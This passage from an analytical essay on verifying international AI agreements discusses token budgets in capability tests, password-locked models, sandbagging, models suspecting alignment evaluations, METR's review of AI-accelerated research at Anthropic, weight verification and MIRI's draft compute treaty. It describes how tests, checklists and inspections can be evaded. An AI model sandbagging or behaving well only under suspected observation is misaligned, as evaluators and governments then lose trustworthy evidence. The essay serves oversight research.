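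AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 80% probability. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a treaty banned models with a horizon of more than 8 hours, the same model would comply when tested with the smaller budget and break the treaty when tested with the larger one. Negotiators would have to write a token budget into the limit, but an attacker with more money could exceed that budget. This would get easier as prices fall, and a criminal gang may soon be able to afford a budget that only governments can afford today.

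The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months.

A score that was still rising when the budget ran out is therefore a lower bound on ability. AISI is trying to find minimum informative budgets, above which a model stops solving harder tasks. These budgets may be small for some subjects. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. If so, a test of biology advice might need far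 fewer tokens than a test of hacking, though AISI has not shown this.

### Why a failure is weak evidence

Success on Zero Energy proves that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model can fail for many reasons other than lack of ability.

Chance is another. Imagine a model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts. If testers run ten attempts, there is a 60% chance that they see no success at all:

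$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

An attacker who makes 60 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent and the target doesn't react to the early ones. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the 60 attempts would total about $10,000.

Testers may also miss an ability that the model has if they give it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but not break into fully hardened ones. AISI later found that the same model solved a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be correct, because the targets differed and the models in AISI's test had a head start. But a negotiator who had read only Irregular's report might have set a limit in the wrong place.

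A developer might also hide an ability on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues simulated this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered it. Training was less reliable when no good examples were available, which is likely for abilities that exceed those of human experts. Evaluators would also need permission to train the model, which a developer hiding an ability would be reluctant to give.

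Testers rely partly on the developer's word. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". METR (2025) reported that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such a checklist is sensible between an evaluator and a cooperative company, but it would be much less useful between rival governments, since a state that had hidden an ability would also lie on the checklist.

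Tests can also overstate ability. In a small METR experiment with real software tasks, an AI agent's code often passed every automatic check but very rarely passed a human review. Counting only the automatic passes would have overrated the agent. This is less of a worry for an agreement that limits abilities, because the parties would want their models to look weak.

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks the ability, and this affects how a treaty should assign the burden of proof. If a model is legal until a test demonstrates a banned ability, developers benefit from weak tests. If it is illegal until tests rule the ability out, few strong models could ever be approved. OpenAI took the cautious approach before it released GPT-6 Astra, announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level based on preliminary tests. A company can accept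 such caution when it means adding safeguards, but governments would find it harder to accept if it meant banning the model.

### Models that suspect a test

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported on an alignment evaluation of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An alignment evaluation puts a model in a situation where it could deceive or disobey people and records whether it does. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in one.

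That figure bears mainly on propensity. If a model behaves well while it suspects that someone is checking, it may not behave as well in ordinary use. The figure doesn't show that the model would have behaved badly without that suspicion, and it doesn't measure whether the model can break into a network.

If a model suspects it is being tested, the test of its ability is distorted only if the model then performs below its best, which researchers call sandbagging. The model would need a reason to do this, such as a goal that a high score would hinder. A model that believes a network is only a harmless exercise might even attack it more readily than it would attack a real company, and so show more of its ability.

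Testers can counter sandbagging by training the model further to do its best on the task, as Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did. Any ability that appears is useful evidence. This remedy doesn't work for propensity, because training a model to behave differently changes the tendency that an alignment evaluation is meant to measure. An agreement about what models tend to do would therefore rest on weaker tests than an agreement about what they can do.

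### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Only the developer can give outsiders the access they need to train a model further or to test an unreleased one. In November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment shows how extensive such access can be and how little of the evidence may reach the public.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

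METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was open about the uncertainty.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
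| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Its estimate that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration was much more tentative, and Tadepalli disputes it.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the company's safety policy, "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and a plausible case that AI is the cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already crossed it. The best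 estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't settle whether progress has reached twice the earlier rate. American officials had the same difficulty with Soviet tests that measured close to the 150-kiloton limit, but they could look at many tests, while METR had one company's recent history.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public would not have learned of this difference between the two versions without an outside reader. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),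 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The contract allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a valuable safeguard against a misleading report, but they don't let readers redo the analysis the way independent seismologists did when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of cheating.

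Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This concern is fair but would be harder to resolve between states. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt an American evaluator's summary of an American company's secrets, and Anthropic could justifiably refuse to show that official in particular the underlying data.

### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

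A rival state that received a fully accurate test report would still need to know which model was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers how two governments could arrange such a test. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the visiting government wants to keep its test secret because the developer could otherwise train a model to fail it.

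The report suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and hides its contents from both. Nvidia's recent chips have a version of this feature. The developer would load the weights and the visitors would load the test. The chip would then release the score and a hash of the weights, signed with a key stored inside the chip. Later, inspectors could pick servers at random in the developer's data centres and have them hash their weights in the same way. If the hashes match, those servers are using the tested weights.

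Specialists already think it is possible to prove which model is running, but a state has more resources for attacking a chip than an ordinary hacker does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Anyone who extracted the signing key could attach a genuine-looking signature to a false result.

Honest developers would also produce mismatches, because companies often serve a compressed copy of a model, with each weight stored less precisely, and that copy has a different hash. Testing a model's full ability makes the problem worse. Some of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards come from training the model to refuse, so a version without them may have different weights from the one customers use. Inspectors would have to verify the link between the two versions, perhaps from a record of the training that separates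 them.

Developers also change their models often. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model later that month. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap could be chance, but a treaty would still need a rule about which updates require a new test. Testing only the newest model wouldn't be enough, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

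Even with identical weights, a model can be more capable in use than it was in the test, because the developer could give it better tools or more tokens. In AISI's data, twenty times as many tokens raised the horizon from 2 hours to 14. Inspectors would have to monitor how the model runs as well as which model it is, and they would need to know about every copy to do so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. A state could still evade the test by submitting an older model and keeping its best one on chips that inspectors had never seen.

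## The draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 operations

Nobody can test a model until it exists, which is too late for anyone who thinks the model itself could cause a catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop large training runs before they start. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They fear artificial superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. They want governments to delay such systems until someone knows how to make them safe, which could take decades.

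Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft treaty therefore limits training compute, which they call only "an available proxy". Much of the rest of the treaty deals with ways that proxy can fail.

### The limits on training

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
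| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

The main limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose it because they expected models trained within it to be harmless with the methods of 2025, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. Under that treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

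The lower limit on further training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can stop developers from improving them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Small fine-tuning jobs would remain legal. The fine-tuning job that defeated added safeguards in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments was hundreds of times too small to need approval, so the treaty would do little to stop people from adapting existing models for harmful purposes.

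For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to hand over its code and training data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, test them, and halt the run if the results were worrying. These tests would show how capable a model now becomes with a given amount of compute.

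Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and argue that a numerical limit avoids disputes over wording. It does, but countries can still dispute the measurements, as they long did over the size of Soviet tests.

### Why the treaty counts chips in sixteens

A ban on large training runs would do little if a state could carry one out in secret. The treaty would therefore require every group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Governments would register the chips' locations and serial numbers and track new chips from the factory.

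The number sixteen follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 running at half its top speed for 8-bit numbers performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day. Sixteen of them would reach the main limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 8.6 \times 10^{19}} \approx 730 \text{ days}$$

or two years. They would reach 10^22, where monitoring begins, in about a week. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule easily but would need great patience to break the ban.

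A larger hidden cluster would reach the limit much sooner. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. At the same speed, 1,000 hidden chips would reach 10^24 operations in 12 days, so some violations could go undetected. But those chips would need more than three years to reach 10^26. The low limit helps because a state that slightly exceeds it is still far from the largest training runs.

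Owners could go on running existing models in declared buildings. Inspectors would have to distinguish this from training, using cameras, power measurements and reruns of sample work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) describes another method, slowing the connections between groups of chips. This would severely hamper large training runs, in which the groups constantly exchange updates to the weights, but would barely affect customers, because running a model for them requires little communication between chips.

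This works less well for reinforcement learning, because much of its compute is used to generate answers, which doesn't need fast connections. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off.

### The ban on research

Better training methods would make these limits ineffective by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that this compute falls by a factor of three each year, while the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues is a factor of six. The table shows how long sixteen H100s would take, if research continued, to match a model that needs 10^24 operations when the treaty begins.

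| Years of further research | Threefold yearly saving | Sixfold yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 2 years |
| One | 8 months | 4 months |
| Two | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Three | 4 weeks | 3 days |

Governments could respond by monitoring smaller and smaller clusters, but they would eventually be inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

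They give two more reasons to restrict research. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, and another such jump might come with little warning. The second is that researchers might find an approach to AI that hardly depends on specialised chips, and counting chips would then no longer help.

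The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites, since both would make cheating easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching anything on the banned list.

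How well would the ban have to work? Take Nesov's guess that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10^26 operations. To match it within the treaty's limit, a developer would need methods 300 times as efficient. At a sixfold yearly saving, that would take a little over three years. To keep such a model out of reach for twenty years, the ban would have to hold the yearly improvement to

$$300^{1/20} \approx 1.33$$

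or about a third. So the ban could leak somewhat and still succeed, but a single undetected discovery on the scale of the transformer would use up about seven years' allowance.

Checking for such discoveries is much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors in certain organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. That is few enough to track, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed, and in his talk Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

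The treaty lets people run existing models because in August 2025 those models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence. That reasoning is harder to defend now that METR has found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI as a major cause. A government could monitor every human researcher and still miss AI agents doing research on its rival's permitted chips. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem. They wrote that once models can speed up the development of superintelligence, an agreement has to control how people use them as well as how developers train them, which would require more invasive checks.

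### Changing the limits

Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of a cluster or the list of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. Governments revise most treaties slowly, if at all, and only a new law can change California's threshold.

An emergency change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues present the veto as a protection against pressure to loosen the rules, which it would be, but it would also let either country block a stricter limit. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, a limit needs to drop by about 14% a month to keep up, so the two governments would have to agree on cuts repeatedly.

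### What the low limit would cost

A limit set this low would catch many models that nobody fears. The compute figures below are for models discussed in earlier sections.

| Model | Training compute | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models | 3 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Llama 3 8B | 7 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |
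| Falcon 180B | 4 × 10^24 | Banned |

The treaty would forbid Falcon 180B and could allow Llama 3 8B, which outperforms it. O'Brien and colleagues were doing safety research, but the treaty would have required them to get approval from two governments' inspectors for each model and to use a filtering method on the approved list. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medicine and other work that it considered safe, but researchers would depend on its judgement.

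Scher and colleagues acknowledge these costs, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's lead. They reply that errors in the other direction are far worse. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. If a developer trains a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control it, and someone may already have copied it.

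That is a good argument for setting the limit well below the dangerous level, wherever that is, but it doesn't show that the limit should be 10^24. Thousands of people already run stronger models than that limit would allow every day, which suggests that a somewhat higher limit would be safe for models trained with the same methods. A better defence of 10^24 is that it leaves a margin for hidden chips and for research that continues despite the ban. By that reasoning, the limit could be higher if verification were better.

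False alarms could also do more harm than the loss of a model. If a state persisted in dangerous work, the treaty would allow others to sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They would need "credible evidence", and the Executive Council would review their actions afterwards. Even the doubtful American charge of Soviet cheating in 1987 was based on seismic measurements, and evidence of secret research would often be weaker than that.

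Critics also object that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for oppression. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence. This answer will convince readers who already expect superintelligence soon. Others have reason to want the safeguards the draft mentions only briefly, such as shared control over the monitoring and narrow limits on what inspectors may collect.

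### A promise to give warning

States that reject a limit might still agree to tell each other what they are doing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Both could still train models as large as they liked. The agreement would be meant to avoid surprise, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

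Compute is a much better measure for this purpose than for limiting capability, because a government only needs to learn that its rival is making an unusually large effort. It can then ask questions, direct its intelligence agencies to the project and prepare its defences.

Mistakes also do less harm under a warning agreement than under a ban. Suppose that 12 of a year's 100 large runs produce a dangerous model, and that the parties set a threshold low enough to cover 50 runs, including 11 of the 12. A ban at that threshold would prevent 39 harmless models, while a duty to declare would only create the nuisance of 39 unnecessary notices. The parties to a warning agreement can therefore set a low threshold. They would still have to lower it as methods improved, and would get no notice of the twelfth dangerous model.

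However, a warning has to arrive in time. Inspectors who discover an illegal run a month after it ended have caught a violation but given no warning. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Monthly inspections of a sample of chips could help enforce a limit but be too slow to prevent a surprise.

The two proposals are compatible. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch how governments might build up to their treaty in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs, which would give both countries practice in monitoring before either had to give anything up.

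### Proof of compliance exposes secrets

Even a modest agreement requires access that is useful to an enemy. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state must reveal enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but what it reveals may expose weaknesses that its rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of openness is both convincing and safe, the two sides won't reach an agreement even if both would like one.

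This conflict could be sharp under the MIRI draft. The chip register would give each government the location of every significant AI cluster in the other's territory. Scher and colleagues see concentrating chips as an advantage because it makes them easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Military planners would see the same register as a list of targets. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered.

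Other parts of the draft protect secrets but make verification less certain. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to military and intelligence data centres, which are also likely places to hide a forbidden training run. The treaty would allow up to twenty short-notice inspections of suspected sites in each country every year, but only with the Executive Council's unanimous consent. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to find a site that the other had hidden.

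Daley's main claim is that in AI these problems make one another worse. Better analysis, for example, can make an agreement harder to keep, even though it should make verification easier. Suppose a company has to report its chips' power use every minute to prove that it is not doing an undeclared training run. Analysts in the rival country, helped by better AI, work out from those reports how large the company's models are and how efficiently it trains them. The company's government then insists on hourly reports instead. These hide the details but leave room for a small secret run, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country point to that gap and demand closer inspection.

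The claim is plausible, though so far it rests on reasoning from nuclear history. Daley recalls the 1963 dispute over how many inspections to allow, in which each side's number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The effect could be weaker in AI than Daley fears if engineers build devices that verify one agreed fact and reveal nothing else, but such devices are mostly still at the design stage.

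Daley adds that the whole bargain depends on neither side expecting a short lead to become permanent. A country that thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage would lose by giving warning of its plans. This may describe Washington's position in 2026. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, writes that the United States wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down cooperation with China and announced an agreement with American companies instead.

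### What six companies signed

That agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general, so the title doesn't refer to the systems that MIRI fears. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should set up:

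| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them |

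The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Neither Mascellino nor Basu reports any limit on compute or capability in the accord, or any duty to give notice of a training run. The accord's first layer covers what models can do and tend to do, which is closer to what people fear than a count of operations, but it only requires companies to monitor these things. An auditor could find that a company's controls work well while it trains a model a hundred times larger than its last, and a company with a far weaker model could fail the same audit.

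The accord could still help a later agreement, because outside auditors would gain experience inside the companies. It also leaves open turning its measures into law. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic and has called for a coordinated slowdown, described the accord to reporters as only "a start".
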